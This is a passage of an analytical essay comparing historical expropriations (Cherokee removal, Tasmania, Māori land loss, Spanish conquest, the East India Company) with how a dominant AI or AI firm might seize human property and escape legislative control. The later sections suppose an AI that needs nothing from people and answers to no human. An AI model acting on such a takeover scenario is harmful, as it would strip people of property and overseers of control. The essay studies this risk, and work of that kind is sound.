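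Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison until he accepted a pardon in 1833. President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce the ruling, and wrote that it had "fell still born". In 1835 a minority faction of the Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the land, and in 1838 the army forced almost everyone else to move to what is now Oklahoma. The usual estimate is that 4,000 people died, though *The Price of Cherokee Removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) gives a considerably lower figure.

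The Cherokee had a treaty and a favourable court judgment, but no official was willing to enforce the judgment. Much later, in the second half of the twentieth century, the Supreme Court revived the judgment's reasoning, and Indian nations now rely on it to resist interference by state governments.

### Tasmania and New Zealand

British colonists settled Tasmania in 1803 without making a treaty or buying land. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. The colonists, who numbered about 24,000 by 1830, grazed sheep on Aboriginal hunting grounds and used transported convicts for much of the colony's work. In the war that followed, Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed at least several hundred Aboriginal people. The government then moved most of the 200 or so known survivors to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. Their descendants, and those of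 Aboriginal women who had lived with seal hunters, still live in Tasmania.

Assadi considers this the most plausible case of a total expropriation that made sense for those who carried it out. The historical record doesn't support his further claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In 1831 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with the leaders of the last main group of fighters and persuaded the group to stop fighting. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that Robinson promised they could one day return to their own country. George Arthur, the governor who fought the war, later regretted that the colony had not made a treaty at the start. The colonists could have negotiated earlier, but they wanted the land and didn't need the people on it.

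In New Zealand the British did make a treaty, the Treaty of Waitangi, which more than 500 Māori chiefs signed in 1840. At the time, about 80,000 Māori, many with muskets, lived alongside some 2,000 Europeans. The English text guaranteed Māori possession of their land for as long as they wished to keep it, and gave the Crown the first right to buy. The Māori text promised the chiefs full authority over their lands and gave the Crown something less than sovereignty. For about fifteen years afterwards, Māori farmers supplied much of the settlers' food and exported wheat to Australia.

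By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori, and in the 1860s the British government sent more than 10,000 troops to fight those who resisted. Māori landholdings fell throughout this period and long afterwards:

| Year | Māori land, in millions of acres | Share of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 66 | Nearly all |
| 1860 | 21 | 32% |
| 1891 | 11 | 17% |
| 1911 | 7 | 11% |
| 1920 | 5 | 7% |

The government confiscated a little over 3 million acres during the wars, only about a twentieth of the total loss. Most of the land was sold. As long as the Crown was the only lawful buyer, it could pay very little. In 1848 it bought a large part of the South Island for £2,000, and settlers soon paid £3 an acre for some of it. From 1865 a special court replaced tribal ownership with titles that named individual owners, often no more than ten. These owners could sell without the consent of the rest of the tribe,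 and surveys and court hearings left many of them in debt.

A people can lose most of its property while the registry and the courts work normally, if the stronger side writes the rules of sale. In 1877 a New Zealand judge called the Treaty of Waitangi "a simple nullity". The government began to offer serious redress only in the 1990s, when two large Māori tribes each received a settlement worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what they had lost.

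### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He took the Aztec capital two years later with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, many of them from the city-state of Tlaxcala. The Spanish needed these allies during the conquest and needed local nobles to govern afterwards, so they rewarded both. Tlaxcala kept its own government and much of its land. A daughter of the emperor Moctezuma received an estate with the right to tribute, and Mexican governments kept paying pensions to the family's heirs until 1934.

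Most people fared far worse. The Crown gave conquerors the right to demand tribute and labour from whole communities. From 1573, officials in Peru made designated provinces send about a seventh of their adult men each year to work in the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. European diseases killed most of the Indigenous population within a century, and forced labour and war added to the deaths.

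Indigenous communities could sue, and often did. From 1592 Mexico had a special court for them, which they funded through a small annual charge on each household. The Crown had reason to listen because it didn't want the conquerors to become an independent nobility. When it tried in 1542 to stop them from passing their labour grants to their heirs, settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy. The Crown withdrew that rule in 1545, then defeated the rebels. The split between the Crown and the settlers gave Indigenous communities some protection, but only as far as the Crown was able to enforce it.

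A dominant state could have a similar split if its legislature and its security services wanted different things.

### A company with an army

The English East India Company began as a group of London merchants. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave them the sole right to English trade with Asia. At first the Company traded in India on terms that local rulers set. When it went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, it lost, and had to apologise and pay a fine to recover its trading rights.

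After 1707 the empire broke up into largely independent provinces. In the 1740s the French and English companies fought each other in southern India and began training Indian soldiers, called sepoys, in European methods. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, seized the Company's settlement at Calcutta, partly because it had built fortifications without his permission. Robert Clive retook the settlement and defeated Siraj at Plassey the following year. Clive had only about 3,000 soldiers, but he had made a deal with one of Siraj's generals and with Bengal's leading bankers, and much of the opposing army stood aside.

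In 1765, after another victory, the Company obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where at least 20 million people lived. It used the taxes to pay for more soldiers, who conquered more territory that it could tax. By the early nineteenth century the Company had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

The emperor was supposed to receive 2.6 million rupees a year in return. The Company stopped paying him in the early 1770s, and he had no way to collect. The Company was better at keeping its promises to people who helped it govern. In 1793 it promised Bengal's landlords that it would never raise their land tax, and British governments largely kept that promise until they left India. But a landlord who paid late could lose his estate at auction, and the peasants who farmed the land had no similar guarantee.

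### How Parliament took control

The Company had escaped the law of Bengal, where it operated, but it was still subject to the law of Britain, where its owners lived. In 1772 military spending, a terrible famine in Bengal and a credit crisis in London left it unable to pay its bills. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and in return limited its dividends, created a governor-general to oversee its territories and provided for a royal court in Calcutta.

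An act of 1784 put the Company's political and military decisions under a board of government ministers. Parliament ended most of the Company's trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833, when it also made the Company stop trading. The Company then governed India on Britain's behalf. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's army and territories to the Crown.

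From 1833 the law guaranteed the East India Company's shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year, and in 1874 the government paid them £200 for each £100 of stock. The dividends came out of Indian taxes, and Indians had no vote in the Parliament that set these terms. The shareholders kept their legal rights, and Parliament had put legal limits on the company, but the people the company ruled had little say over either.

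Parliament had several advantages over the Company. The Company's privileges expired every twenty years or so unless Parliament renewed them. Its directors, warehouses and auctions were in London, within reach of British officials. Its army was months away by sea and depended on the Royal Navy to keep the French out. The army's officers were British subjects who mostly hoped to retire to Britain, so they were unlikely to fight the Crown. The Company also needed to borrow. Even the surplus Clive had expected from Bengal, about £1.65 million a year, was much smaller than the British government's revenue of around £10 million.

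Even so, 85 years passed between the first act and the last. Many members of Parliament owned Company stock or had made fortunes in India. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to put the Company under government-appointed commissioners. The Company campaigned against the bill, George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who supported it as an enemy, and the Lords rejected it.

A state facing a firm with a dominant AI might have none of these advantages. The firm might not need loans or trading privileges, and its machines would have no families at home or pensions to lose. Its robots could be in the same country as the legislature. A legislature could copy the expiring charter by licensing the largest data centres for a few years at a time, but this would work only if the firm still needed a licence when the current one expired.

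The government of Bengal is a closer parallel for most countries. In Bengal, the Company was a foreign firm with soldiers, a powerful home state and friends among the local elite. A country that hosts a dominant firm's data centres could be in a similar position, even if the firm's home government keeps control of it.

### Was taking it a mistake?

Assadi is right that many conquerors let the people they conquered keep their property. In his AXRP interview he mentions the rulers of Hyderabad, who kept their state throughout British rule and lost it only in 1948, to independent India. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown promised to respect its treaties with the Indian princes, who still ruled about two-fifths of the country. Assadi also describes a Mongol plan to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture. The adviser Yelü Chucai is said to have stopped it by proposing to tax the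 Chinese instead.

In each of these examples the conqueror needed some of the people it conquered. The princes helped Britain govern cheaply, and the Chinese paid taxes. The owners who kept their property were also mostly an elite. *Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) says that colonial rule in India enforced the property rights of the elite, while most people had no civil or property rights. A retired teacher who owns a flat and a bond is more like a peasant than a prince, and a dominant AI might not need either group.

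Partial expropriation can also be very large. Assadi prefers Jefferson's policy of turning the Cherokee into modern farmers, who would need less land, and then taking most of the land they no longer needed through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. He thinks this was economically rational, though not necessarily just. He estimates that the Cherokee would have needed perhaps a tenth of their land.

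His claim that removal was a mistake is harder to assess. The government budgeted $500,000 for Indian removal as a whole and spent about $75 million, according to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of the historian Claudio Saunt's book. But an exhibit on the American history site Bunk calls the policy a spectacular success at creating wealth, because it opened the land for cotton plantations worked by enslaved people.

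Those who gained often did not bear the cost. Removing the Cherokee cost the two sides together roughly $9.24 million in 1838 dollars. Gregg and Wishart estimate that American taxpayers bore about 44% of this, or $4 million. The Cherokee bore most of the rest, chiefly by losing land without compensation. Georgia gave much of that land away by lottery, so a winner could get a farm for a small fee while taxpayers elsewhere paid for the army, much as Jefferson had feared. A policy can therefore be foolish for a country and still attract enough support to pass. Saunt, in *Unworthy republic*, stresses that removal was not inevitable and passed Congress by a very narrow margin.

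A single dominant AI would be less likely to make this kind of mistake, because it would bear all of the stronger side's losses from a seizure. But those losses would be smaller if it needed nothing from its victims.

Assadi thinks that Jackson's broken promises made other Indian nations less willing to negotiate and so worsened later wars, but the growth of the army could also explain the increase in fighting. Treaties far outnumbered battles from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, according to research by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney summarised in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. They attribute the change to the standing army that the government built up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Settlers who wanted land had usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but the army now did more of the fighting.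 Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, similarly concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land. Many nations went on signing treaties until Congress ended the practice in 1871, which suggests that weakness left them little choice even when they had good reason to distrust the government.

The critics' reading is too sweeping in one respect. Carlos and colleagues point out that by the mid-eighteenth century even settlers accepted that Indian nations owned the land they had not sold. American courts and officials later weakened those rights as the balance of power shifted. Some communities also managed to stay. In Michigan, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Indigenous people moved west, and some of those who stayed used the annual payments for land they had given up to buy other land at public sales. Carlos and colleagues think these communities succeeded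 probably because settlers wanted land in Michigan less than land in places like Georgia. That would offer little protection against an AI that can find a use for almost any land or energy.

### Where the strong needed workers and where they needed land

Acemoglu and colleagues looked for a general pattern in what Europeans did with their power. Since there are no income figures for 1500, they used the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000 as a sign of prosperity. They compared it with income per head in 1995 across 41 former colonies. Places that had been more urban in 1500 were usually poorer in 1995, and ten percentage points less urbanisation went with about twice the income. They found the same pattern when they used population density in 91 former colonies.

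For example, about 9% of people in what is now Guatemala lived in towns in 1500, and nobody did in what is now Uruguay. Guatemala was then an estimated 42% richer, but by 1995 Uruguay was about twice as rich as Guatemala.

They argue that Europeans chose different institutions in different places. Where many people already lived, colonisers could tax them or force them to work, so they set up "extractive" institutions that gave a small elite power over everyone else. Europeans settled in large numbers in sparsely populated places and demanded secure property rights for themselves. When industry arrived, these settler colonies had many people who could safely invest in it.

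An early expedition to Argentina illustrates the difference. The Spaniards who founded Buenos Aires in 1536 could not capture enough local people to grow food for them. They nearly starved and moved upriver to Paraguay, where more people lived and the Spaniards could enslave them.

Critics dispute both the data and the explanation. In *The reversal of fortune thesis reconsidered*, Green (2010) adds urban data, corrects the figures for arable land, and finds a reversal at best for Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Acemoglu and colleagues had found a weaker relationship when they left out these four countries. In *The 'reversal of fortune' thesis and the compression of history*, Austin (2008) argues that the theory lumps together very different periods and colonies. For example, in African colonies with few settlers, colonial governments had an interest in supporting African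 businesses as well as taxing them.

In *Persistence of Fortune*, Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014) confirmed that territories that were prosperous in 1500 tended to be relatively poor later, but found that the descendants of peoples who were prosperous then still tended to be prosperous. They think this supports the view that skills and education mattered more than institutions.

Acemoglu and colleagues note that much of the original population of the settler colonies did not survive colonisation. North America became rich, with some of the world's most secure property rights, but mostly for the newcomers. Carlos and colleagues argue that settlers' property rights grew stronger as Indigenous rights grew weaker. An economy of AIs could likewise have excellent courts, secure titles and very fast growth while people lost what they had owned.

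Being needed did not guarantee good treatment either. The miners at Potosí were so useful that the Spanish forced them to work. People also needed some power of their own, or a powerful ally, to keep their property and freedom.

### How far the comparison goes

Five well-known cases can't show how likely expropriation is. Several conditions also changed together in most of them. For example, the Cherokee lost their foreign allies at about the time settlers came to outnumber them heavily, so it is hard to tell how much each change mattered.

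In some ways, the cases look too gloomy as a guide to AI. European diseases weakened many peoples before or during conquest, and racism made settlers willing to do things they would not have done to one another. An AI might have no such hatred. People also have a chance to shape an AI's motives before it becomes powerful, a chance the Cherokee never had with the voters of Georgia.

Other differences make these cases look too hopeful as a guide to a dominant AI. In most of them, the stronger side still needed people. More than four-fifths of the soldiers in British India in 1857 were Indian, which is why their rebellion nearly ended British rule in the north. The stronger side also had rivals, and people at home who objected on moral grounds. Missionaries went to prison for supporting the Cherokee, and humanitarian campaigners in London pressed for a treaty with the Māori. An AI that answered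 to no human would have no such objectors within it, though a firm or state that controlled an AI would still contain people who might object.

None of these powers produced most of the world's output, either. The economist Angus Maddison roughly estimated that in 1820 Britain produced about a twentieth of it and India about a sixth, mostly on farms that Indians worked. The East India Company ruled much of India's economy, but could not have run it without Indians.
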